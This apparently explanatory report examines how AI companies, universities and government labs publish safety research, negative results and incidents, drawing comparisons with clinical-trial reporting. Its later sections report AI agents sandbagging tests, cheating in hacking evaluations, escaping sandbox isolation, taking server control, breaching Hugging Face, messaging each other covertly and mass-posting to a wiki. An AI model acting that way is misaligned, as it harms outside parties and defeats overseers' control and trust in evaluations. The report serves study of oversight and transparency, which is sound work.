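*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* is the most direct comparison of companies and universities. It covers generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The 2026 journal version has the same cut-off, so it does not cover the past 20 months.

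The researchers took most of the papers from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. They added others from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites, partly because OpenAlex had nothing by Anthropic. They then searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "robustness", and used an OpenAI model to check whether each matching paper was about safety or reliability. Of the 9,439 papers, 1,178 passed both tests.

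Many of these papers have authors at several institutions, so the study used fractional authorship, which splits each paper among institutions according to their share of its authors. If a paper has two authors at OpenAI, one at Stanford and two at Oxford, OpenAI gets 0.4 of a paper and Stanford gets 0.2. The other 0.4 isn't counted, because Oxford isn't in the study. After this adjustment, the 1,178 safety papers count as 693, with 438 for the universities and 255 for the companies.

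Fractional authorship divides credit fairly, but it understates how many papers a company can block. In the example, OpenAI gets credit for two-fifths of the paper but would normally have to approve all of it.

By this measure, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. One of the study's tables has a row called "All Generative AI", with 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers. The row appears to exclude the safety papers, since the two figures add up to 9,439 only when the 1,178 safety papers are included. Using the adjusted version of that row as the total would overstate the shares, at 20% for companies and 14% for universities.

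A company can raise safety's share of its publications by publishing less of everything else, so the companies' higher share doesn't necessarily mean that they put more of their effort into safety. If a company has 20 safety papers and 80 others, safety is 20% of its output. If it then holds back half of the others to keep them from rivals, safety rises to 33% of what it publishes. Anthropic's policy is generally not to publish its capabilities research, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as dataset sizes for several of their largest systems. The four-point gap may therefore partly reflect secrecy about capabilities.

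The company figures also mostly reflect Google's output. After the adjustment, Google and DeepMind account for 969 of the 1,527 company papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 126. Meta's total is probably too low, because the researchers didn't collect papers from its website.

The study also leaves out OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards. This is a serious gap for anyone studying whether companies hide findings, because companies publish many of their results on jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities in system cards. If a company moved its test results from papers to system cards, the study would count it as publishing less about safety.

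### Risks in everyday use

The researchers also searched the papers for keywords about areas where AI products could do harm once people were using them. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The table gives the number of matching papers in each area, adjusted for authorship.

| Area | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 |
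| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 24 | 28 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

The universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper overall, and between six and seven for every company paper on misinformation. The companies might have written so little about misinformation because it would be embarrassing to publicize how well their models write propaganda. Lack of data wasn't the reason, since companies can see what their users ask for and academics normally can't.

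But hallucinations, in which a model states something false as fact, are embarrassing too, and companies published almost as many papers on them as universities did. These papers made up twice as large a share of the companies' output as of the universities'. One likely reason is that customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, while few will pay extra for one that refuses to write propaganda. Commercial usefulness therefore explains both results better than embarrassment does. A paper on hallucinations can also present a fix, and a company's reviewers would presumably be happier to approve that than a paper that only measures the problem.

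The keywords are crude, however. A paper about using a language model to filter spam would count as a misinformation paper. The numbers are also small. If the companies had matched the universities' 6%, they would have published about 93 papers in these areas instead of 67, a difference of 26 in just over five years. None of the papers on behaviour from either sector dealt with addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them, although families were already suing over such cases. University researchers had no product to protect and still didn't cover these topics, so a topic can go unstudied without anybody suppressing it.

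### DeepMind's steep fall

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* also charts how many generative AI papers each institution published per year. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply from 2023 to 2024, and by more than any other institution's, excluding Meta, whose figures are incomplete. The researchers suggest that DeepMind may have published less on purpose, citing the Financial Times report on its stricter rules. They also point out that DeepMind was changing from a pure research lab into one that builds Gemini, and people building a product have less time to write papers.

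The chart covers all of DeepMind's generative AI research, so it doesn't show that safety papers fell. Output also dropped notably at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which weakens the secrecy explanation because the universities had no embargo. The field was growing at the time, and three leading machine learning conferences accepted 8,905 papers in 2024, up from 6,619 the year before. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley probably didn't lose interest in language models that year, so part of the fall may come from the data, for example if OpenAlex was slow to add recent papers. DeepMind's fall was larger than theirs, which is some evidence of a real change, but the chart can't show whether an embargo or a reorganisation caused it.

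### What three companies chose to study

In an earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted company research more finely. They looked for papers on how to develop AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They included a paper if it was on the website of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or if its first author worked at one of these companies. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024.

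Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training, and 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to turn the numbers inside a model into concepts that people can understand. Another ten covered robustness (how well a model behaves on unusual inputs) and nine covered safety evaluations. Four areas had almost nothing:

- **Model organisms of misalignment** (1 paper). Researchers deliberately create a model that deceives or misbehaves, then test whether safety methods work on it.
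- **Safety by design** (2 papers). This means building systems that are safe from the start, for example with a mathematical proof that they will behave in certain ways.
- **Multi-agent safety** (none). This concerns the risks that arise when AI systems interact with each other.
- **Control** (none). Control methods limit the damage a model can do even if it has goals its developer didn't intend.

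Delaney and colleagues explained this pattern by asking whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Research on human feedback helps with reputation and usefulness because it makes chatbots less offensive and more helpful. Interpretability might help a company obey future rules that require AI decisions to be explainable. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies to become much more interested in model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and thought these areas might progress slowly unless governments, charities or academics paid for them. They didn't include control in this list, even though it had no papers.

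The analysis behind the forecast left out the values of a company's staff and leaders. That may be one reason the forecast looks too pessimistic about research on model organisms, at least at Anthropic, which has since posted such research on its alignment blog.

The study notes that it could have missed research that went unpublished because of commercial secrecy, the effort of writing papers, or the risk that foreign governments could use the results. The reasons for withholding also vary by topic. Interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, while some robustness research could help attackers get past a company's defences. A company might therefore do equal amounts of both but publish half as much on robustness, for reasons that most people would accept.

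Delaney and colleagues issued a corrected version of their study in September 2024 because a fault in the code behind the first version had excluded some relevant papers.

### Safety papers at the big conferences

A 2026 count covers every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. A language model classed 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. The number of safety papers rose from nine in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even though the 2026 figures don't yet include NeurIPS.

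Interpretability was again popular, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Only nine papers were on control and five on model organisms. University researchers can submit to these conferences without permission, so a topic's absence from company papers doesn't show that companies are suppressing it. Model organisms and control may be new topics, or their researchers may prefer to publish elsewhere. The count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears.

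A second pass through the papers' full text found about 600 with links to a list of safety organisations and funders. Each organisation's count depends heavily on how papers are credited. If each paper is credited only to the organisation that led it, the top three are MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers (48 papers), Mila, an academic AI institute in Quebec (46), and Google DeepMind (42). Mila's figure is somewhat high because the classifier applied looser criteria to organisations that weren't companies. If a paper counts for every organisation with an author on it, DeepMind leads with 107, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51.

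For DeepMind, 42 is the better estimate of how many papers it led, but 107 is closer to the number it could have blocked. The three companies together had authors on at most 232 papers, about a tenth of the conference total. That is a small share for companies that build some of the most capable models, though they also publish a lot outside conferences.

The organisations on the list are publishing more each year, but the rest of the field is growing faster. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a listed organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Many of the other authors presumably work at universities, but the count has no breakdown by sector. A university address also doesn't mean that public money paid for the work. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers.

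*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found similar growth across ten conferences, from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The two counts agree less on individual topics. Silva found 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, while the three-conference count found 55. The three-conference count includes most of 2026, which explains some of the difference. The rest probably comes from how each count separated neighbouring topics, although both used DeepSeek models to sort the papers. Claims that rest on the size of one small category may therefore be unreliable.

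Silva also found that about 94% of the 2,182 safety papers relied on automated metrics, such as a model's score on a standard test. Only 0.8%, or about 17 papers in six years, used evidence from deployed systems, compared with 4.8% of papers on AI ethics. Limited access to companies' data must be part of the reason, but ethics researchers face the same obstacle and used such evidence six times as often. Safety researchers seem to be choosing questions they can answer with a benchmark.

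### How the definition changes the ranking

Silva's main complaint is that safety research ignores racism. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its title or abstract. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because studies of social bias were normally counted as ethics rather than safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counted bias as part of safety and found that companies had largely left research on it to academics. Universities therefore look more active in safety research when the definition includes bias.

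ETO's *Research Almanac*, a database from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses the broadest definition of AI safety. ETO wrote its own definition because the leading research repositories have no single category for the field. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that its classifier found about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The database covers only published research with an English title and abstract.

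Universities and state research bodies hold eight of the top ten places in ETO's current table, which covers 2019 to 2024. Carnegie Mellon leads with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588. Microsoft is tenth with 326. In ETO's separate ranking of companies, the top ten includes Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and appliances, with 93 articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

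Anthropic publishes much of its research on its own websites, where a database of academic articles can easily miss it. ETO's broad definition of AI safety research also probably includes work on things like the reliability of driver-assistance systems. The publication counts therefore don't show that Bosch knows more than Anthropic about the dangers of AI.

The ranking is also not very stable. ETO's previous update named Google as one of the three biggest producers, along with Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. In the current table, no company ranks higher than seventh. The two periods share five of their six years, so much of Google's fall probably comes from changes in ETO's data or classifier rather than anything Google did. The American share of articles also fell between the two updates, from 30% to 21%. Google's lower position therefore doesn't prove that it has become more secretive.

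### Counting posts on company websites

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) also avoids missing what companies put on their own sites, because it takes its sample from those sites. A blogger collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's list of publications. A Google model then estimated from each title how likely the piece was to be about safety. The estimated share of safety work rose at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but clearly fell at Anthropic. The blogger concluded that Anthropic's reputation for safety came mostly from its work around 2023.

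This conclusion is shaky because the count left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which has many safety posts that don't appear on the company's main site. Anthropic may have moved its more technical safety work there while using the main site to talk about its products. The blogger gave a similar explanation, that the product side of the company had become more vocal.

The companies' lists also include different kinds of work. DeepMind's has a lot of scientific work unrelated to Gemini, which the company can publish without helping its rivals and which lowers the share for safety. The count gives a post on OpenAI's front page the same weight as an entry in DeepMind's index, though the post is a bigger event. A classifier that sees only titles can also mislabel entries. Even so, the exercise shows that a company could change its apparent commitment to safety by moving posts from one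 web address to another.

### Little work or little release?

All these counts include only published findings, so they leave out any results that labs kept internal. Two companies could each publish ten safety papers a year, even if one has 15 safety researchers who release nearly everything and the other has 150 who leave most of their results in internal memos.

Staff numbers would help show whether companies publish few safety findings because they do little safety work or because they don't release it, but companies rarely publish these numbers in a usable form. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that all the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that rough estimate is close, a lack of safety work could explain much of the companies' low output. But Calvin French-Owen's account of unpublished safety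 work at OpenAI suggests that companies also leave some of their work unreleased, and that this contributes to the low output too.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored nine AI companies on 37 indicators, including how much technical safety research they publish. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, warns that it's hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. It sent the companies a survey to fill some of the gaps, but four of the nine didn't return it. A company with a low grade may therefore be doing little safety work, or doing a reasonable amount without disclosing it.

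Even research on how companies handle these problems internally comes mostly from academics. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviewed 161 empirical papers on the subject. Of these, 87% had at least one academic author, and about 20% had at least one author with an industry affiliation. Companies presumably review their own practices too, but they seldom turn reviews written for managers into papers.

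Publication counts can show that researchers in one sector publish on a subject and those in another don't. This difference would be evidence of suppression only if the second group were known to have done the work. A sudden drop in output from a team that kept the same staff and subject would be stronger evidence than a low total, and a drop only in unflattering results would be stronger still. None of these counts covers individual teams over time or separates unflattering results from the rest.

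Publication counts also don't reflect how much each paper leaves out. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. The share of experimental papers that provided both code and data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. More than a third of the experimental papers from 2024 still lacked code, data or both, which makes them harder for outsiders to check.

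### The missing government labs

The comparison of companies with universities and the two company-only counts all leave out government labs. ETO's table includes one large state body, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which ranks third with 494 articles. But the academy's scientists publish much as university staff do, so it is a poor guide to AISI or CAISI.

Conference counts would miss much of what AISI and CAISI publish, because both often release test results as reports on their own websites, such as AISI's account of the Zero Energy attacks. When government researchers write a paper with a company, as CAISI and AISI did for the study of agent hijacking, the fractional authorship method in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* would also miss their contribution. It would count the company's share but discard the government's, just as it discards Oxford's in the earlier example.

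## Who publishes negative results?

Publication counts don't separate flattering results from unflattering ones, so most of the evidence on negative results in AI safety comes from individual cases. A failed safety method mainly disappoints the researchers who worked on it, but bad news about a product can drive away a company's customers.

### The file drawer

Researchers leave negative results unpublished (Rosenthal's "file drawer problem") because a paper about a failed experiment takes about as long to write as one about a success, but is harder to publish and attracts fewer citations. *Reproducibility* (2025) adds that funders may favour positive results, and reports that AI researchers seldom publish negative ones.

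When negative results go unpublished, a useless method can look good even if every researcher is honest. Suppose twenty groups each test a new way of getting models to refuse harmful requests, and the method does nothing. At the usual 5% significance level, each group has a one in twenty chance of seeing an improvement by luck. On average, one group will see an improvement, and the chance that at least one will is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

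Suppose twenty groups test a useless method, and only the one that gets a positive result by luck publishes. Readers will see a single positive paper and think a useless method had only a 5% chance of producing that result. If they could see all twenty experiments, they would recognise one success in twenty as what luck alone would produce. The published improvement will probably also look large, because in a small study only a large fluke reaches statistical significance.

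Psychology studies report negative results more often when a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results, a format called a Registered Report. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers but only 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap.

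A method can also look good because researchers compare it with a weak baseline, meaning a poor version of the alternative. The same paper describes a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations about fluids. In 93% of them, the researchers claimed to beat conventional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

### Sparse autoencoders against a simple classifier

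Google DeepMind's 2025 report on sparse autoencoders is one of the best-known negative results in AI safety. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers that people can't interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites each list as a combination of "latents", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped each latent would match a recognisable concept, and many spent years on the method.

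Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the method helped with the practical task of detecting harmful user requests. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses all of the model's internal numbers at a given point. They trained the classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, including unfamiliar jailbreaks.

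The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single autoencoder latent couldn't fit its training data. One using about twenty latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The comparison slightly favoured the probe, because the team had used autoencoders to find and remove formatting differences that might otherwise have skewed its results. Smith and colleagues still thought autoencoders were useful for debugging, but they made basic research on them a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

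The result was most embarrassing for the team that published it, which had built and released a large set of these autoencoders. Publishing it also let rivals avoid wasting money on the same idea, so a company that cared only about its lead might not have published it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted the results informally because it didn't think they were a good fit for a paper. It had used the same format in an earlier update for replications and negative results that didn't meet its standard for a paper. The team took the idea from Anthropic's monthly updates.

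Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* a month earlier. Whenever autoencoders seemed to help, for example in spotting poor-quality data, simpler methods did about as well. In a blog post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers, who had wanted autoencoders to do better, admitted that promising results had misled them at first and that the improvements disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

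Publishing this paper did its authors little harm, because ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted it. A null result about an obscure method would have been much harder to publish. The paper is also not purely academic. Two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the DeepMind report, so Google presumably had to approve both publications.

### Where academics publish failures

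Academics can benefit greatly from showing that somebody else's method fails. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, then at MIT and Berkeley, examined nine new defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. They got past six defences completely and a seventh partly. The result embarrassed other academics, because a major conference had just accepted all nine defences. The paper won a best paper award at ICML.

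Reviewers can see the skill in breaking a defence, however, while someone who spends three months on an idea of their own that doesn't work has less to show for it. Since 2020, machine learning researchers have run workshops for negative results called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", and language researchers have had the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP. *Reproducibility* recommends more funding for such workshops. More funding might not help much, because hiring committees give workshop papers less weight than main conference papers, and an academic with a spare month may prefer to start something new.

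AI could make failed experiments quicker to write up. In 2025, reviewers for one of the "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" workshops accepted a paper that an AI system from the company Sakana AI had written about a training technique that hadn't worked. Sakana withdrew the paper, as it had planned. Someone still has to check such papers, but lack of time is becoming a weaker excuse for not reporting failed experiments, at companies as well as universities.

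### Unfavourable results from AISI

In December 2025 AISI published a largely negative result about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a contest between two AISI teams. One team trained five models. Some underperformed on tests unless they received a password, and the others were decoys. The second team tried ten methods to identify the sandbagging models.

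Reading transcripts and prompting the models to confess failed to detect sandbagging. Probes of the models' internal activity worked fairly well until the first team gave the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. Training a model on a single correct example from the test restored its full performance every time. But this also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Real sandbagging may also look different from the behavior of password-locked models.

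The result is awkward for AISI because its tests are less useful if models can hide their abilities. But publishing it also supports the case for giving AISI more access to models, since the more promising methods need deeper access than companies often give outside testers. A government lab should find this kind of failure fairly easy to publish.

AISI also published results that reflected less well on it. According to its list of posts, it reported in April 2026 that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name despite its countermeasures. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking abilities, which gave anyone who had relied on its earlier scores a reason to doubt them. In one case, AISI had accidentally set up a test that was impossible to solve, and the model tried to get into the institute's own systems.

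AISI has also published negative results about a partner's product. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (tampering with code that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The finding mainly embarrassed OpenAI, which evidently kept cooperating, since AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra. NIST, by contrast, never released its 2024 red-teaming report.

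Companies also publish bad news about their own products, as Anthropic did with the blackmail experiment, but the dispute over OpenAI's economic research suggests that they aren't always willing to.

### What clinical trials reveal

Medicine has a partial solution to the problem of not knowing how many studies were run. Researchers must register many clinical trials in a public database, normally before or soon after the first patient joins, and list the outcomes they plan to measure. If a trial ends and no results appear, anyone can see that they are missing. Registration also makes it easier to notice when researchers drop a disappointing outcome and report a different one.

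The US law on posting trial results dates from 2007. It applies to sponsors, the organisations responsible for trials, who post their results on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 13,327 trials that the law probably covered. Only 13.4% had results within the one-year deadline. Duke Health's *Clinical Trial Sponsors Fail to Report Results to Participants, Public* (2015) gives the figures by funder:

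| Funder | Reported within a year | Reported by September 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 17% | 41.5% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 8.1% | 38.9% |
| Other government and academic | 5.7% | 27.7% |

These figures probably understate how well companies obeyed the law. A check of a sample suggested that 45% of the industry trials weren't required to report, compared with 6% of NIH trials and 9% of the others.

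The gap was much wider in Europe. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) covered 7,274 trials whose results were due. Commercial sponsors had posted results for 68.1% of their trials, compared with 11.0% for non-commercial sponsors. The major sponsors with the lowest reporting rates were universities.

However, results missing from the register may still be public. Goldacre and colleagues searched for 100 of the trials with no results on the register and found results for 46 in journals and five elsewhere. Universities may report more of their results in journals, which bring academics more credit than a register entry does.

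A later American study, *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020), found that sponsors had reported the results of 40.9% of 4,209 trials on time. Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time as sponsors that were neither companies nor part of the US government. The government's own trials were the least likely to be reported on time, according to The Lancet's *Fewer than half of US clinical trials have complied with the law* (2020).

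The FDA (2026), which regulates medicines in the US, estimated in the spring that 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%, so even with a public register there is some doubt about how many trials should be counted. The FDA didn't break its estimate down by sector. *Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia*, a recent study of that one country, did compare sectors and found posted results for 48% of completed industry trials and 4% of the others.

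### Do companies really publish more?

The companies' lead can disappear once journal articles count too. Nelson, Tse and colleagues, in *Comparison of Availability of Trial Results in ClinicalTrials.gov and PubMed*, randomly sampled 100 trials from each of four kinds of funder and looked for results on the registry or in journals at least three years after each trial had finished collecting its main data. They found results for 50 of the industry trials, 60 of NIH's, 71 of those from other federal agencies and 64 of the rest. Industry's gap with NIH could easily be chance, but its gap with the other agencies probably isn't.

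TranspariMED's *Study*, a summary of this research, points out that the sample mixed trials that legally had to report results with trials that didn't. Companies may therefore be good at obeying reporting rules but no better than anyone else at publishing voluntarily. A study of one class of diabetes drugs, *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, also suggests that the law affects whether sponsors report results. They posted results for 110 of the 124 trials the law covered, but for only about a quarter of the others.

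Companies' trials also tend to make their products look good. In a 2017 review of drug and medical device studies, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies were 34% more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions. The companies might have tested better products or chosen easier comparisons, so this doesn't prove that they hid anything.

Erick Turner and colleagues found stronger evidence of hidden negative results in 2008, when they compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the FDA's files. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 negative or questionable trials, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published as if they were positive, and only three were published as negative. As a result, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, compared with 51% in the FDA's files. Turner's team could make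 this comparison because companies had to submit their trials to the FDA to get the drugs approved.

### Staff, enforcement and motive

Companies had one of the best reporting records on the registries, partly because large companies employ people to meet such requirements. Commercial motives alone therefore don't decide what sponsors report. Goldacre and colleagues note that universities are legally responsible for reporting their trials, but the work falls to a professor or administrator who may have left by the time the results are due. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, thinks academics who don't report unsuccessful trials are more likely to lack a career incentive than to be concealing the results deliberately.

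More staff and clearer rules seem to help academic centres report trial results. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of American academic centres. The share with a policy on reporting results was 68%, up from 35% in a 2016–17 survey, and the median staffing for this work had risen from 0.08 to 0.5 of a full-time post. *Improving ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* (Patton, Basaca and Brown, 2018) found that compliance at Stanford improved sharply over 17 months after the medical school set up a central office and began sending department heads regular reports.

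Public pressure can partly replace fines. *New study* (DeVito) reports that the share of European trials that had published their results when due to do so rose from about half to just under 85% by early 2024, after Goldacre's team launched a website ranking sponsors by name and British hearings drew attention to the problem. Such gains may not last when the rules change. According to *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026), a 2026 study found that half of trials were breaking a newer European transparency law.

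American enforcement has been weak. The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $14,000 a day for each trial with missing results, but by May 2026 it had sent only eight warning letters and imposed no fines, according to TranspariMED. In October it sent letters to two more companies (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

If governments required AI labs to report negative results, large companies would probably comply better than university groups, which rarely employ anyone to do such paperwork. Regulators would need to pay for staff at universities. They would also need to check the reports, because a company could file every form without being candid.

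### Could AI safety studies have a register?

AI safety has no general register of experiments, and in most places a company can release a model without a regulator's approval, so no regulator has a complete file of tests like the one Turner used. Copying the medical system would also be difficult. A clinical trial is expensive and needs ethical approval, so there is an obvious moment to register it. An AI researcher may run fifty small experiments in an afternoon, and could easily wait for the results and register only the experiments that worked.

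Registration would suit large, planned studies better, such as the tests a company runs before releasing a model. The company could list the tests in advance and state what score would count as a failure. Readers would then notice if a result were missing from the system card. Machine learning researchers tried a version of this at a NeurIPS workshop in 2020, where reviewers judged proposals before the authors ran the experiments, but the practice hasn't become standard.

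Medical AI gives some idea of what a register could reveal. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (2025) found 316 studies on ClinicalTrials.gov that had finished before 2021. Of these, 65 (21%) had disclosed results within three years. Across a larger set of studies, publication rates were similar for hospitals (12%), universities (15%) and companies (14%). The true rates are probably higher, because the search could miss papers that didn't mention a study's registration number. But the similarity is some evidence that university researchers leave as large a share of their results unpublished as companies do.

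## Who reports incidents?

An incident may affect computers outside the lab responsible, so the victim, a journalist or another lab can report it first. A failed experiment leaves no trace outside the lab that ran it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI all had to decide what to disclose about the same kind of incident, so their decisions can be compared unusually directly.

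### Five labs, one kind of incident

In each case, models acted against real people or computer systems outside the lab during a test of their hacking abilities. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google happened in tests run by Irregular, an outside company that had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment and breached Hugging Face. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose.

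The table shows when each lab learned of its incident and what it published. Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's case with METR, is also a nonprofit.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First event | 11 July (Hugging Face breach); related activity from May | April | Not disclosed | May | 25 July |
| First internal warning | Late May | None known | None known | None known | 28 July |
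| Discovery | 20 July | 24 July | Late July, according to Irregular | Late July, according to Irregular | 28 July |
| Public notice | 21 July | 30 July | 5 or 6 August | 18 September | 4 August |
| Full report | 26 August | 30 July (detailed blog post) | None known | None known | 4 August; follow-up on 23 October |
| Outside review | METR and Redwood, 26 August | METR, planned | None known | None known | METR, planned |

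Meta's dates are the least certain. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates the company's disclosure to 5 August, but Fortune (2026) reports that The Information broke the story on 6 August and that Meta then confirmed it.

OpenAI gave public notice one day after discovery, Anthropic after six days, AISI after seven, Meta after roughly one or two weeks, and Google after about seven weeks. AISI is in the middle, but one government lab and four companies are far too few to rank the sectors. The delays also depend on what counts as discovery. OpenAI gave notice one day after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, but about eight weeks after its staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

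### OpenAI's early warnings

OpenAI gave most of the dates in its technical report of 26 August. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and getting onto the internet, neither of which OpenAI had intended. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had crashed an internal server, responders found that the agents had also taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

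According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July response to the crash didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen agents using one in May.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July and realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

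OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. But it apparently didn't know before 20 July that its agents had breached Hugging Face, so its earlier silence about the breach looks more like poor internal communication than a decision to hide it. It did already know that its agents had got round their isolation, a safety finding that other labs running similar tests could have used. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw the agents had exploited, but the public heard nothing about the agents' behaviour. Software companies have well-established routines for reporting flaws in other companies' products, but OpenAI had no comparable routine for reporting misbehaviour by its own models.

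OpenAI's one-day turnaround is only weak evidence of openness, because the company had little chance of keeping its role secret. Hugging Face had already disclosed the incident publicly, and its investigation had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

The first public notice, from OpenAI (2026), gave preliminary findings, some of which needed correcting. It said the agents were looking for the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The notice also left out the message board and the early warnings. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first spoke publicly about the May events on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference. Even so, a rough account that needs correcting is more useful to other possible victims than five weeks of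 silence.

### The wiki incident

A separate OpenAI case better shows what the company does when no victim has spoken up. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had written about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept it secret while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach, according to the Reuters account in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

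According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI said it had treated the wiki incident as a case of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared, and the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The distinction is reasonable, since the wiki posts did much less harm than the breach, but it meant that the public learned of the posts only because reporters found them.

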